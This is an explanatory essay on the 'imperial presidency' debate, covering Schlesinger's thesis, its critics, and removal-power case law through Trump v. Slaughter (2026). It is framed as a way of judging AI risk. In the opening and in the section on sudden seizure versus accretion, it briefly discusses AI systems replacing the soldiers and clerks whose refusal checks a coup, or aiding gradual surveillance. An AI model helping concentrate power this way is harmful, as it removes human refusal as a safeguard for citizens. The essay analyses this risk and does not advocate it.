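# Imperial presidency or resilient checks? Two accounts of American executive power and their use in judging AI risk

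## Presidential power, its checks, and the two accounts

"Imperial presidency" is the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr.'s term for an American presidency that has taken over powers the Constitution gives to Congress or shares with it. Schlesinger made the charge in a 1973 book, and critics of presidential power have continued to make it. Others read the same history more hopefully, as one in which presidents have done outrageous things and courts, Congress, reporters or voters have discovered and stopped them. People who worry that artificial intelligence could help one officeholder or a small group take control of a government have recently joined the dispute, because American history offers a long record of how well a republic's defences have worked.

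### What the Constitution gives to whom

The federal government has three branches. Congress (the House of Representatives and the Senate) makes the laws; the president heads the executive branch, which carries them out; and the federal courts decide cases. The Constitution of 1787 spends far more words on the powers of Congress than on those of the president. Section 8 of Article I lists eighteen powers of Congress, including the powers to tax, borrow, regulate commerce, declare war, raise armies and write the rules that govern them (*The Constitution of the United States*, National Archives transcription). The last lets Congress pass whatever laws are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the powers of the whole government, including the president's. Under section 9, no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that permits the spending.

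The president's powers take up four paragraphs of Article II. He commands the armed forces, pardons federal offences, may demand written opinions from the heads of departments, receives ambassadors and must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". He can make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree, and he needs the Senate's consent to appoint judges and senior officials. Article I gives him one large part in lawmaking, the veto. A bill he sends back becomes law only if two thirds of each house vote for it again.

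Such a short list could mean that the president has few powers, or that presidents can decide for themselves what else the office includes. The law professor Saikrishna Prakash, in *From a Fixed, Limited Presidency to a Living, Flexible, Boundless Presidency*, argues that the founders wanted a strong executive, stronger than most state governors of the day, but one with firm limits: a president could not suspend a statute, start a war, or create and fund an office on his own. However, they wrote few of those limits down as prohibitions, and the eighteenth-century meaning of a phrase like "executive Power" has since faded. Article I gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted", while Article II vests "the executive Power" in a president without that qualifier. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Executive Vesting Clause*, the Supreme Court has, with some exceptions, accepted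 that these words confer more than the powers Article II lists. Unitary executive theory holds that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, and its central question is whether "the executive Power" includes a power to dismiss every executive officer.

### Four sources of presidential power

A president's power comes from the constitutional text, statutes, past practice, and control of staff and information.

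Congress delegates when it passes a law that leaves the real decision to the executive. It may tell an agency to regulate trade or pollution in the public interest, and the agency, which answers to the president, then writes the binding rules. Prakash says Congress does this because it values flexibility, lacks expertise, and would rather not take the blame for burdensome rules. Critics call this abdication, a term that covers both giving away powers and failing to defend them.

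Congress delegates power most dramatically through emergency law. Elise Wirkus (2026) writes in *Presidential emergency powers, explained* that a president who declares a national emergency gains temporary use of authorities that Congress approved in advance. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the president to declare the emergency formally and name the statutes he means to use (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Brennan Center for Justice, a progressive law and policy organisation, had listed 150 legal powers that a declaration can unlock. In *One Emergency After Another*, an article highly critical of President Trump's use of emergency powers, Ben Diamond (2026) says that nearly 100 emergency provisions carry no meaningful condition beyond the declaration itself.

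A "temporary" emergency can last for decades. The first entry in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* is the emergency over Iran of November 1979, which the government renewed in November 2025. Presidents ended others, including those over Nicaragua, South Africa and Haiti, after three to six years. Many entries concern sanctions on foreign governments, so the number of emergencies still in force is weaker evidence of domestic power than it seems.

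Presidents can also gain power through practice, without anyone voting on it. In 1950 President Truman sent troops to fight in Korea without asking Congress, calling it a "police action" rather than a war. Later presidents used force on their own authority in Grenada, Kosovo and Libya, among other places, and executive-branch lawyers now treat these cases as evidence that the power exists. Many of the legal opinions that make this argument come from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. According to Prakash, its lawyers argue that repeated practice puts a "gloss" on executive power, and each new opinion tends to build on earlier ones. If he is right, any action that Congress leaves unchallenged becomes part of the legal case for the next one.

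The last and most mundane source of presidential power is staff. One person cannot supervise a federal workforce of more than two million. Since 1939 presidents have had the help of the Executive Office of the President, which includes the budget office and the National Security Council. Prakash puts its size at almost 2,000 people. Congress pays for the office, but several of its most powerful staff members, such as the chief of staff and the national security adviser, take their posts without a Senate vote. These aides tell the president what the departments are doing and push the departments to do what he wants. They also give him much influence over what outsiders learn, and a president who knows more than Congress about a war or a surveillance programme argues from a stronger position.

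An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on Article II or on a delegation from Congress. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* traces this rule to a 1952 Supreme Court decision. A later president can generally revoke an order. The number of orders issued each year is a poor measure of presidential power. Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins* points out that before 2025 no year since 1952 had as many as 100, yet hardly anyone thinks the presidency became less powerful over that period. Presidents can also use more than twenty other kinds of directive.

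### Who can stop a president

A check is any institution or group able to stop, expose or punish an act of the executive. Congress has the strongest formal powers. It can refuse money, rewrite a statute, hold hearings, reject nominees, censure a president by resolution, and impeach him. In an impeachment, the House brings charges by majority vote, and the Senate removes the president if two thirds of the members present vote to convict. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can sustain a veto or block a conviction, so a president who keeps the support of that many, usually from his own party, has little reason to fear an override or removal. Congress tried to get around the veto in the National Emergencies Act, which originally let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that needed no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such resolutions unconstitutional. Since then, as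 Diamond notes, ending an emergency against a president's will has in effect taken two thirds of both houses.

Courts can declare an act unlawful and order officials to stop. The standard example is *Youngstown*, the 1952 decision in which the Supreme Court barred President Truman from using emergency authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which still guides judges, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. The Court has since ruled against presidents of both parties on statutory grounds, striking down President Biden's student loan relief and, in February 2026, the global tariffs President Trump imposed under an emergency statute.

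Judges, however, can act only when someone who has suffered a harm brings a lawsuit. Prakash points out that people hurt by an illegal act can often sue, but an illegal act that benefits someone may leave nobody with standing to do so. Courts also decline to rule on some subjects, which they call "political questions". They have mostly stayed out of disputes over who may start a war, and they often decline to review the declaration of an emergency (as opposed to what the president does under it).

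Officials inside the executive branch can object, delay, resign, testify or pass documents to a reporter. Inspectors general, the watchdogs within agencies, can investigate. OLC, a source of expansive legal theories, can also act as a check. Under President Kennedy's 1962 order, a draft executive order goes to the budget office and then to the attorney general, who has delegated the legal review to OLC. If either disapproves, the draft may go to the president only with their reasons attached. But Richards finds no penalty for skipping these steps, and presidents have skipped them for important orders. A president can also dismiss many of the officials who might object.

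The press can expose abuses for the other checks to act on, which matters most when they are secret, but it cannot force anyone to do anything. Voters elect a president every four years and a new House every two, so they can give his opponents control of Congress halfway through his term. They cannot vote out a president in his second term, because the Twenty-second Amendment, ratified in 1951, bars him from running again.

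### The two accounts as exact claims

The imperial presidency account holds that presidents can do more without fresh consent from Congress than presidents could several decades earlier, and that after most of the increases their power did not return to its previous level. Michael McConnell, a constitutional scholar, gives a recent version in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* (2026). He argues that the attacks of September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic each left the White House more dominant than before, and that powers George W. Bush invoked as extraordinary "have become ordinary".

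Presidential power can grow without presidents getting their way more often. A president may gain power relative to Congress while losing control of a growing bureaucracy. Gerald Ford complained after leaving office that an order could go out from the White House and arrive in the field mutilated. The growth was not necessarily wrong, either. Prakash, who regrets it, concedes that people who want constitutional meaning to change with the times will find it awkward to explain why the presidency alone should stay the same.

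The resilient-checks account concerns what happens to particular acts. It holds that when a president commits a flagrant abuse, some check exposes and reverses it, and that we can expect the same in future. A flagrant abuse is a visible act that breaks a recognised legal or moral line and harms identifiable people or institutions. Reversal can mean ending the act, compensating the victims, punishing those responsible or taking away the power that made the act possible, and a government can end the act without ever taking away that power.

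Both claims can be true of the same history. Suppose that presidents over a century take a hundred steps that enlarge their office, and that the checks undo all five of the flagrant ones. The other ninety-five remain. Something similar happened during the Korean War. The Supreme Court stopped Truman's seizure of the steel mills within months, but his decision to fight the war without a vote of Congress was not stopped, and on Prakash's reading it became the foundation for seventy years of presidential war-making. Someone who looked at only one of these decisions could conclude that the system had worked or that it had failed, depending on which one they chose.

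The two accounts disagree most about whether the checks will keep working. If the growth in presidential power weakens the checks themselves, for instance by letting a president dismiss officials who would have objected, then past reversals are a poor guide to whether future abuses will be reversed. The resilient-checks account's claim that flagrant abuses are reversed is also nearly true by definition if historians call an abuse flagrant only once a court or a committee has condemned it. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to choose cases by how they looked when the president acted.

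### Sudden seizure and accretion

A sudden seizure is an attempt to take control in one short episode, outside the constitutional order. President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea attempted one by declaring martial law in December 2024, and was then impeached. Accretion is the growth of power through many small steps, most of them lawful or arguably lawful when taken. Much of the power Bush gained after 2001 came this way. McConnell stresses in City Journal that Bush asked Congress for his most dramatic and lasting powers, including wider surveillance, and that large majorities of both parties approved them.

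People who study AI and the concentration of power have to decide which of two risks to plan for, and the two accounts point them in different directions. AI systems might replace the soldiers and clerks whose refusal can sink a coup, or they might make it easier each year for a president to watch and direct everything beneath him. The resilient-checks account is more useful for judging the first risk, because it covers how the checks have performed against open lawbreaking. It is easy to apply that record to the second risk too, but the defeat of visible abuses is weak evidence about the effect of a thousand lawful software purchases. The long-run level of presidential power matters more there, though a century of growth in that power doesn't show whether an army would obey a plainly illegal order.

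## Schlesinger's argument in The Imperial Presidency

Arthur Schlesinger Jr. was an unlikely critic of strong presidents, having written admiring books about Andrew Jackson, Franklin Roosevelt and John Kennedy and worked in Kennedy's White House. Louis Koenig notes in *Reassessing the “Imperial Presidency”* (1981) that those books had encouraged other writers to argue for an activist president. In March 1973, as the war in Indochina continued and the Watergate scandal grew, Schlesinger began what he meant to be a pamphlet. By August he had written 200,000 words, and *The Imperial Presidency* came out that November. According to *The Emperor Is Dead, Long Live the Empire* (2023), an essay on the book's influence, the newspaper columnist Tom Wicker had already applied the phrase “imperial presidency” to Richard Nixon's White House in January 1972.

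### How the power moved

Schlesinger starts from the claim that the framers gave Congress the decision to go to war, even a small one. Congress received the power to declare war and to grant letters of marque and reprisal, which licensed private ships to attack a foreign country's vessels. *The Constitution and Presidential Leadership* (Schlesinger, 1987) treats these letters as the eighteenth-century equivalent of a retaliatory strike. On that reading, a president can't bypass Congress by calling an attack limited.

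Schlesinger blamed presidents for usurping decisions that belonged to Congress, and Congress for abdicating by letting them. In *The Imperial Temptation*, an essay in The New Republic from about 1987, he explains the abdication. Members of Congress and judges trust their own information and judgment on domestic questions, but generally not on foreign ones. Reporters and voters generally lack that confidence on foreign questions too, so they all hand the decision to the president.

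Secrecy protected the power presidents had gained, because members of Congress cannot object to an operation they do not know about. Schlesinger accepted that weapons plans, negotiating positions and intelligence sources need secrecy, but he called secrecy "a guarantee of the abuse of power". His main example was executive privilege, the claim that a president may withhold information from Congress. Nineteenth-century Congresses accepted refusals in particular areas because the refusals seemed reasonable. Later presidents, Nixon above all, came to treat refusal as a constitutional right that nobody could review.

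Finally, Schlesinger argues that presidents who had grown used to deciding alone in foreign affairs began to do the same in domestic government. In *Dealing With an Out-of-Control President*, an article for The Atlantic, Schlesinger (1973) called Nixon's goal a "plebiscitary presidency". Such a president answers to the voters once every four years. Between elections he governs by decree as far as he can, and only impeachment can hold him to account.

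This last step is the least secure. In the book, Schlesinger called Watergate "a symptom, not a cause", a line quoted with approval in an essay on Nixon published by Chicago Booth, and described Nixon's administration as the culmination of a long trend. But in the Atlantic article he put great weight on Nixon's character. He wrote that Nixon had set the moral tone and that people who had served earlier presidents did not recognise the White House. The two explanations are only loosely compatible. Decades of war powers may have given Nixon the means and the excuse, while his temperament made him use them against opponents at home. But then a different president who inherited the same powers in 1969 might never have used them against domestic opponents.

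### Polk, Lincoln, Roosevelt, Truman and Nixon

In 1846 President James K. Polk sent troops into land that both Texas and Mexico claimed. Fighting broke out, and Congress declared war. Schlesinger uses Polk to show that a president can use his command of the army to leave Congress little real choice. Abraham Lincoln, then a congressman, objected in 1848 that the framers had meant no one man to hold the power to take the country into war. Schlesinger adopted that principle as his own standard.

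As president, Lincoln went much further than Polk. During the Civil War he suspended habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to make the government justify his detention to a judge, and took many other steps without waiting for Congress. Schlesinger uses Lincoln as his example of a real emergency, in which a president exceeds his normal powers to save the country and the extra powers lapse once the danger has passed.

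Franklin Roosevelt is a mixed case. In June 1940, as German armies overran France, the French prime minister begged him for help. Roosevelt promised supplies but said that only Congress could make military commitments. Over the next eighteen months, as Koenig recounts, he gave Britain fifty destroyers in exchange for bases, moved troops into Greenland and Iceland, and ordered the navy to shoot at German vessels on sight. Schlesinger largely excused him. He argued that Roosevelt had to improvise because the threat was unprecedented and many in Congress were isolationists, and that Roosevelt still acknowledged that the power to go to war was not his.

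Harry Truman made no such acknowledgement when he sent troops to Korea in June 1950. Schlesinger defended Truman's authority to do so at the time, which led the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin to class Schlesinger among the "high-flying prerogative men". In 1973 Schlesinger took back only part of that defence. According to *The Inflation of Executive Power*, a review in The New Leader, he still accepted the Korean action because the United Nations had sanctioned it, but he thought Truman had "dangerously enlarged" the power of later presidents to start a major war. This position is awkward, because a United Nations resolution does not give a president powers that the Constitution gives to Congress, and if the act was lawful, it's hard to see why later presidents should not repeat it.

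Truman seems to have wanted to set the precedent. Lawfare's *Presidents and War Powers*, a review of the historian Michael Beschloss's 2018 book on wartime presidents, reports that Truman preferred not to ask Congress, partly because he believed the Cold War required a president who could use force quickly. He admired Polk, who, he said, "regularly told Congress to go to hell on foreign policy matters".

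Like Prakash, *Truman, Korea, and the Constitution* (1996) treats Korea as the leading precedent for using force without Congress. It argues that if Truman acted lawfully, the charge that Cold War presidents led the country into unconstitutional wars has little support beyond small operations such as Grenada and Panama, which had dozens of precedents. This is a good argument against the word "usurpation". But the imperial presidency account also includes the claim that presidents after 1950 did on their own what earlier presidents had gone to Congress for. That claim is about practice, so it would hold even if every lawyer agreed with Truman.

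Schlesinger's evidence on Nixon comes from both foreign and domestic policy. Nixon bombed Cambodia in 1969 and 1970 without telling Congress. At home he used impoundment, the refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated, to shut down programmes he disliked. Earlier presidents had impounded funds too, but in Schlesinger's account none had used the practice to overturn statutes. A secret White House unit also carried out burglaries and wiretaps in the name of national security. Schlesinger conceded that a president could argue more or less plausibly for impoundment and executive privilege, but he thought this administration was unique because of its long list of possible crimes.

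### Why the power stopped returning

*The Imperial Presidency* describes presidential power as rising and falling, though people often read it as a story of unbroken growth. Koenig, for example, described Schlesinger's thesis in 1981 as a "steady linear progression of power". But one of the book's early chapters is titled "Congress Makes a Comeback", and Schlesinger repeated the point in The New Republic. During the Civil War, Secretary of State William Seward told an English journalist that Americans elected a king every four years. Within a dozen years that theory had faded, and Woodrow Wilson, then a young scholar, was describing the American system as "congressional government". Presidents gained power again after the war with Spain in 1898 and during the First World War. Then Congress rejected Wilson's peace treaty, and in the 1930s it passed neutrality laws that Roosevelt could not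 stop.

In Schlesinger's account, presidential power rose in each emergency up to 1941 and then returned to about its earlier level. After Pearl Harbor the emergency did not end, because the Second World War led into the Cold War and Americans lived with what his New Republic essay calls a conviction of chronic international crisis. Congress had usually taken its powers back once peace returned. Without that peace, the wartime presidency became partly permanent.

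This explanation can be tested against history. If permanent crisis sustained presidential power, that power should have fallen when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

### Primacy without supremacy

Schlesinger never wanted a weak president, and he thought foreign policy needed presidential "primacy", meaning that the president leads, proposes and acts first. He opposed "supremacy", in which the president decides alone and Congress learns about it afterwards. In the Atlantic article he reduced this to a rule for both branches: they must share all great decisions of government, and if either tries to make a shared power exclusive, the other should stop it.

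The distinction is clear in extreme cases. Roosevelt asked Congress for the Lend-Lease Act of 1941, which permitted large-scale aid to Britain, whereas Nixon hid the bombing of Cambodia. The distinction is much less clear for Roosevelt's order to shoot on sight, which Schlesinger forgave because the crisis was real and the president had, on the whole, explained himself to the public. A reader who didn't already admire Roosevelt might judge the order differently. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called Schlesinger an old-fashioned hagiographer, and the charge is somewhat persuasive here because his test depends so much on whether a president used his power responsibly.

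Schlesinger wanted to keep the presidency strong, and his remedies reflected that. He rejected proposals for a six-member presidency because, he argued, nobody would know whom to impeach. He also worried about Senator Sam Ervin, who led the congressional counterattack. Ervin wanted Congress to be able to veto any executive agreement with a foreign government within sixty days and to have the last word on executive privilege. Schlesinger asked whether anyone would have wanted Senator Joseph McCarthy's committee to hold that power in the 1950s. He preferred a smaller White House staff, more independent cabinet members and a public less in awe of presidents.

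For similar reasons he criticised drafts of the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that tries to limit how long a president can fight without Congress. *The Emperor Is Dead, Long Live the Empire* reports that he thought its restraints were unsound and perhaps counterproductive. In the Atlantic article he wrote that a president bound by many small laws could, like Gulliver, always break loose. He thought only politics could control a president, because presidents rule by influence and cannot last once Congress, the press and the public withdraw their consent.

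By 1987 Schlesinger was less sure that politics was enough to restrain presidents. He complained that the War Powers Resolution had failed to restrain them in Lebanon, Grenada, Libya and the Persian Gulf. He also described a secret order of January 1986 in which President Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and told the director of central intelligence not to report them to Congress, although the law required a report. Schlesinger had earlier warned against small legal restraints, but he now wanted a few strong ones, backed by criminal penalties, because officials had broken such laws without being punished.

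### His later verdicts

Schlesinger returned to the book twice. In 1989 he added a 79-page epilogue, concluding that Reagan had revived some, but not all, of Nixon's national-security excesses. In 1998, with President Clinton under investigation by an independent counsel and facing impeachment, he judged the imperial presidency dormant. By early 2001 Beschloss was ready to declare it over.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reached the opposite conclusion about the same president. It pointed to Clinton's use of force in Haiti, Iraq, Sudan and Bosnia, and above all to the 78-day air war against Serbia in 1999, which he fought without the approval of Congress. It judged the imperial presidency to be as unconstrained as at any time since Vietnam. Cato was arguing for a cause, but the military actions are well documented, and on war powers it has the better case. Schlesinger himself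 had written in 1987 that crippling a president does not cripple the office. In 1998 he seems to have forgotten this and concluded from Clinton's humiliation that the presidency itself had been weakened.

The 1990s are also evidence against permanent crisis as a full explanation, because presidents kept ordering military action without congressional approval after the Cold War ended. Perhaps precedent and a large standing military were enough by then to sustain the practice.

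Moments after George W. Bush addressed Congress on terrorism in September 2001, Beschloss said approvingly on television that the imperial presidency was back, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Return of the Imperial Presidency?*. Schlesinger reissued *The Imperial Presidency* in 2004 with a new introduction. He wrote that Bush's war on terror had put an unprecedented strain on the Constitution, and he called the invasion of Iraq "the needless war".

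### Ford's "imperiled presidency" and Koenig's reassessment

Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon, said in 1980 that the country had "not an imperial presidency but an imperiled presidency". Many people agreed with him. Congress had passed a series of laws to restrain the executive, and voters had just turned out two presidents in a row. Koenig reported a count of more than seventy constraints on foreign policy that Congress had put in spending laws. As late as January 2001, the political scientist Richard Neustadt argued that scandals and other forces had weakened the office for three decades, according to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Diminished Presidency*.

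Schlesinger answered Ford by pointing to Reagan, who governed under the same restraints, had a successful first term, won re-election easily and used force abroad several times. He thought Ford and Carter had struggled because they were not very good at the job. This is a convincing reply to the claim that the reform laws had crippled the presidency. It is less convincing against Neustadt, who thought of presidential power mainly as the power to persuade other politicians, because a president can find it harder every year to get a bill through Congress and still be free to order an air strike.

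Koenig's reassessment is the fullest of the early replies. He argued that Schlesinger had underrated Congress, and that a president who claims an imperial power does not necessarily have it. Only a year after the New Deal's triumphant start, the Senate defeated Roosevelt on a treaty and on an arms embargo, and Congress overrode his veto of an increase in veterans' pensions. Congress rejected Nixon's modest legislative proposals more often than those of any other modern president, and it ended the war in Cambodia by cutting off funding.

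He also thought the word "imperial" did harm, because it lumped the New Deal and civil rights together with secret wars and made the public suspicious of presidents just when the country needed leadership on inflation and energy shortages. Schlesinger would have agreed with much of this, since he had warned in 1973 against crippling the presidency at home because of its excesses abroad.

Koenig's best point is that Congress funded the Vietnam War every year, knew what it was funding, and could have stopped at any time. He took this as proof that Congress had power all along. But holding a power and declining to use it is what Schlesinger meant by abdication. The Cambodian case is also less reassuring than Koenig made it sound, because Congress could not cut off funds for the bombing until it learned that the bombing was happening.

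### World power as the cause, and the date of the change

Other critics accept that presidential power grew but deny that presidents seized it. The journalist Henry Fairlie wrote earlier in 1973 that the president resembled an emperor because the United States had an empire. *The Emperor Is Dead, Long Live the Empire* develops this idea, arguing that a country with worldwide interests and a vast military will have a president who dominates decisions about war, whatever resolutions Congress passes. The Lawfare reviewer also doubts that early precedents mattered much. He thinks Polk would have provoked Mexico whatever James Madison had done in the War of 1812, and that the growth of national power explains more than the weakening of constitutional scruples.

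Schlesinger partly accepted this view, writing in 1987 that presidential initiative had grown less from "presidential rapacity" than from the needs of an ever more complex society. But he denied that being a great power required an imperial president. He argued that a country could still consult Congress if it used force only for vital interests, but not if it set out to save the world, because it would then always be in an emergency. The disagreement affects the choice of remedy, because if the country's world role is the cause, laws about war powers don't address it, and only a smaller foreign policy will reduce presidential power.

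Scholars also disagree about when presidential power began to grow. Schlesinger and Beschloss trace the growth to the early republic and see Korea as one large step among many. Others date the real change to June 1950. Corwin's view was close to theirs. In 1951 he dismissed earlier presidential uses of force as mostly fights with pirates, small naval landings and chases after bandits across the Mexican border. He was right about the difference in scale. Madison and Polk both obtained declarations of war from Congress, although Polk had left it little choice, whereas Truman fought for three years without one.

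Whether 1950 was the turning point affects how we explain the growth of presidential power. In Schlesinger's account, no single decision was decisive, and a Congress that resisted Truman would only have slowed the process. If 1950 was the turning point, one president brought about most of the change within days, and Congress might have prevented much of what followed by insisting on a vote that summer.

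### Rudalevige and Ackerman

The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige asked in *The New Imperial Presidency* (2005) what had happened to the restraints that Congress built after Watergate. Schlesinger called the book "a grand sequel" to his own. Rudalevige found that presidents kept pushing against the restraints and met little resistance. He attributed this more to abdication than to crisis, arguing that checks and balances do not work automatically and fail when the people who should operate them stop making the effort.

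Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, was more alarmed than Schlesinger. In *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010) he argued that the office had become dangerous, whoever held it. Primary elections could favour extreme candidates, White House staff could override the departments, and the president's own lawyers could write opinions that justified what he wanted to do. If Ackerman is right, electing a decent president does little to reduce the danger, because the next one inherits the same office. Schlesinger had hoped that a more sceptical public and a better choice of president would do much to restrain the presidency, whereas Ackerman wanted a new tribunal inside the executive branch to rule on the legality of presidential acts before they became established practice.

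## Unitary executive theory and its adoption by the Supreme Court

Ackerman's fear that the presidency is dangerous in anyone's hands depends partly on whether officials can refuse a president and keep their jobs. Under unitary executive theory, Congress cannot give that protection to officers who exercise executive power. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court made much of the theory law in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), by six votes to three. President Trump welcomed the decision as "greatly increasing Presidential Power", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the decision, presented it as a return to what the First Congress had settled in 1789. Trump and Roberts could both be right, because the executive branch does much more now than it did then, so an old rule about who controls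 it gives a president far more power.

### Removal, direction and exclusivity

The theory's defenders draw three claims from Article II's grant of "the executive Power", which are often treated as one. The removal claim is that the president may dismiss any officer who exercises executive power, for any reason or none. The direction claim is that he may tell those officers what to decide, even when a statute specifically assigns them the decision. The exclusivity claim is that he holds all the executive power, so Congress cannot create a body that enforces the law outside his control.

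A president might want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, to drop a case against a friendly company. If he can only remove commissioners, he has to publicly fire those who refuse and then ask the Senate to approve replacements. If he can also direct them, his order is binding. In *Slaughter*, the Court ruled on removal and did not hold that a president may make an agency's decisions himself. The difference may be small in practice, because commissioners have good reason to obey a president who can fire them at any time.

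The three claims concern who controls the execution of the laws and add no power to the federal government, so someone could hold all three and still want very few federal laws. They also differ from the arguments that George W. Bush's lawyers made about surveillance and detention after 2001, which people often called unitary executive theory too. Prakash, for instance, defends a broad removal power but thinks that presidents may not start wars on their own.

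### Why control over agencies enlarges the presidency

The First Congress created three executive departments, for foreign affairs, war and the treasury. The FTC alone now administers about 80 statutes. It writes rules with the force of law, judges alleged violations in its own proceedings and sues companies for penalties that can reach billions of dollars.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority in *Slaughter* but wrote separately about its consequences. After 1935, he argued, Congress gave independent agencies (those whose heads the president could not freely dismiss) large powers to make law and decide disputes. It may have done so partly because it believed that no president could easily take control of them. The Supreme Court has now removed the limits on dismissal but left the powers in place, and Gorsuch wrote that they "have just been reassigned to the President".

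He also thought that controlling many agencies together would give the White House more power than controlling each one separately. A company that has displeased the White House might survive an investigation by the broadcasting regulator, but survival would be much harder if the FTC also banned one of its trade practices and the securities regulator announced a new offence. Gorsuch pointed to September 2025, when the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission objected to a late-night host's remarks and told broadcasters they could do things "the easy way or the hard way".

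In one respect the change is smaller than it looks, because presidents already chose the chairs of most of these agencies and influenced their budgets. Justice Sonia Sotomayor notes in her dissent that the FTC's priorities shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. That seems to conflict a little with her claim that the decision "reshapes our Government", but both can be true if independence mattered mostly in individual cases. A new president could usually get an FTC that was tougher or softer on mergers, but would have had much more trouble getting it to pursue a particular critic. Protection against that kind of targeting matters most to anyone worried about abuse.

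### The text and the summer of 1789

The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, so Roberts infers the president's power to remove officials from the document's structure. He argues that the framers chose one president over a council so that the public would know whom to blame. The president cannot execute the laws alone, so he needs assistants. If they could use his power against his wishes, he could no longer answer for it, so he must be able to dismiss them.

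Sotomayor accepts that there is only one president but denies that this gives him an unlimited power to remove officers. Article II lets the president appoint senior officers only with the Senate's consent, and only to offices that Congress has created. She finds it odd that a document so careful about appointments would give him unlimited power over dismissals without saying so. The British Crown had no such power, because Parliament could restrict the removal of royal officers. Sotomayor cites the legal historian Jed Shugerman, who found that the Crown could not remove the holders of many high offices in England, some of them at cabinet level. In *The Federalist*, the essays written to win support for the Constitution, Alexander Hamilton said that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts replies that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that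 by 1793 Hamilton clearly placed removal among the president's powers.

Both sides spend the most time on the debate lawyers call the Decision of 1789. The House was creating a department of foreign affairs and had to decide how its head could be removed. Some members thought the Constitution required the Senate's consent, others thought Congress could choose any arrangement, and a few believed impeachment was the only way. James Madison argued that removal was part of the executive power, which Congress had "no right to diminish or modify".

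The draft bill described the secretary as removable by the president. Madison and his allies first defended that phrase, but several days later they decided to remove it because it might suggest that the president's power came from Congress. The House deleted the phrase and instead named an official to take charge of the department's papers "whenever the said principal officer shall be removed from office by the President". The bill became law in that form, and Congress used the same approach for the war and treasury departments.

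Roberts reads this as a victory for Madison's whole position. Shugerman, in work that Sotomayor relies on, describes the final wording as strategic ambiguity. The House voted separately on adding the new clause and deleting the old one, and different groups of members could support each step for different reasons, so the majority for the wording does not prove that a majority accepted Madison's theory.

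The historians' more damaging point is that the House debated whether the president needed the Senate's agreement to dismiss someone, and no version of the bill addressed whether Congress could limit his reasons, for example by requiring neglect of duty. Roberts answers that the two questions "are one and the same", since Congress cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution. That is a reasonable inference, but the House did not vote on it. Prakash, whose later work Roberts quotes in support, concluded in 2006 that the votes of 1789 had not committed Congress to the idea that it was powerless to limit removals.

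The early statutes don't settle the matter. In 1790 Congress set up a commission to manage the national debt and included the chief justice and the vice president, whom the president could not dismiss from those offices. But he could dismiss the other three members, who were cabinet secretaries, so the commission is a weak precedent for an agency whose members are all protected. Sotomayor also cites research by Jane Manners and Lev Menand, who found that people at the founding broadly understood a fixed term of office to rule out dismissal before it ended. If they are right, Congress limited removal from the start whenever it gave an officer a fixed term without adding that he served at pleasure.

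This evidence favors Roberts's view that early presidents could dismiss department heads without asking the Senate. It also favors Sotomayor's view that nobody settled whether Congress could require a good reason for a dismissal, which was the question that decided *Slaughter*.

### From Myers to Seila Law

The Supreme Court first fully addressed the president's power to remove executive officers in *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had dismissed the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required. The Court held the statute unconstitutional by six votes to three, with Justices Holmes, Brandeis and McReynolds dissenting. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that a president must be able to remove people "for whom he can not continue to be responsible". His reasoning covered almost every executive officer,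 but the case concerned only a law that gave the Senate a veto over dismissals.

That difference became important nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt alleged none of these. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, although four of the justices had been in the *Myers* majority. It kept the *Myers* rule for "purely executive" officers but held that the rule did not cover FTC commissioners, whose work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

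Courts at first applied the 1935 decision broadly to protect multimember boards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts. Congress relied on it too. Within weeks of the ruling, the House added removal protection to the National Labor Relations Board bill, saying it wanted to write the decision into the statute.

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) gave Congress still more room to limit the removal of officials. It concerned the independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials and whom the executive branch could dismiss only for good cause. Prosecution is clearly an executive function, so the 1935 categories could not justify the restriction. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for seven justices, dropped the categories and asked whether the restriction unduly interfered with the president's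 ability to do his job, and found that it did not. Scalia dissented alone, arguing that Article II gives the president "all of the executive power", not just some of it.

Roberts stresses that *Morrison* abandoned the reasoning of the 1935 decision, while Sotomayor stresses that it extended the result. Both are accurate. The Court no longer believed that the FTC was not executive, but it continued to uphold the removal protections, which left them vulnerable to any later majority that cared more about the reasoning.

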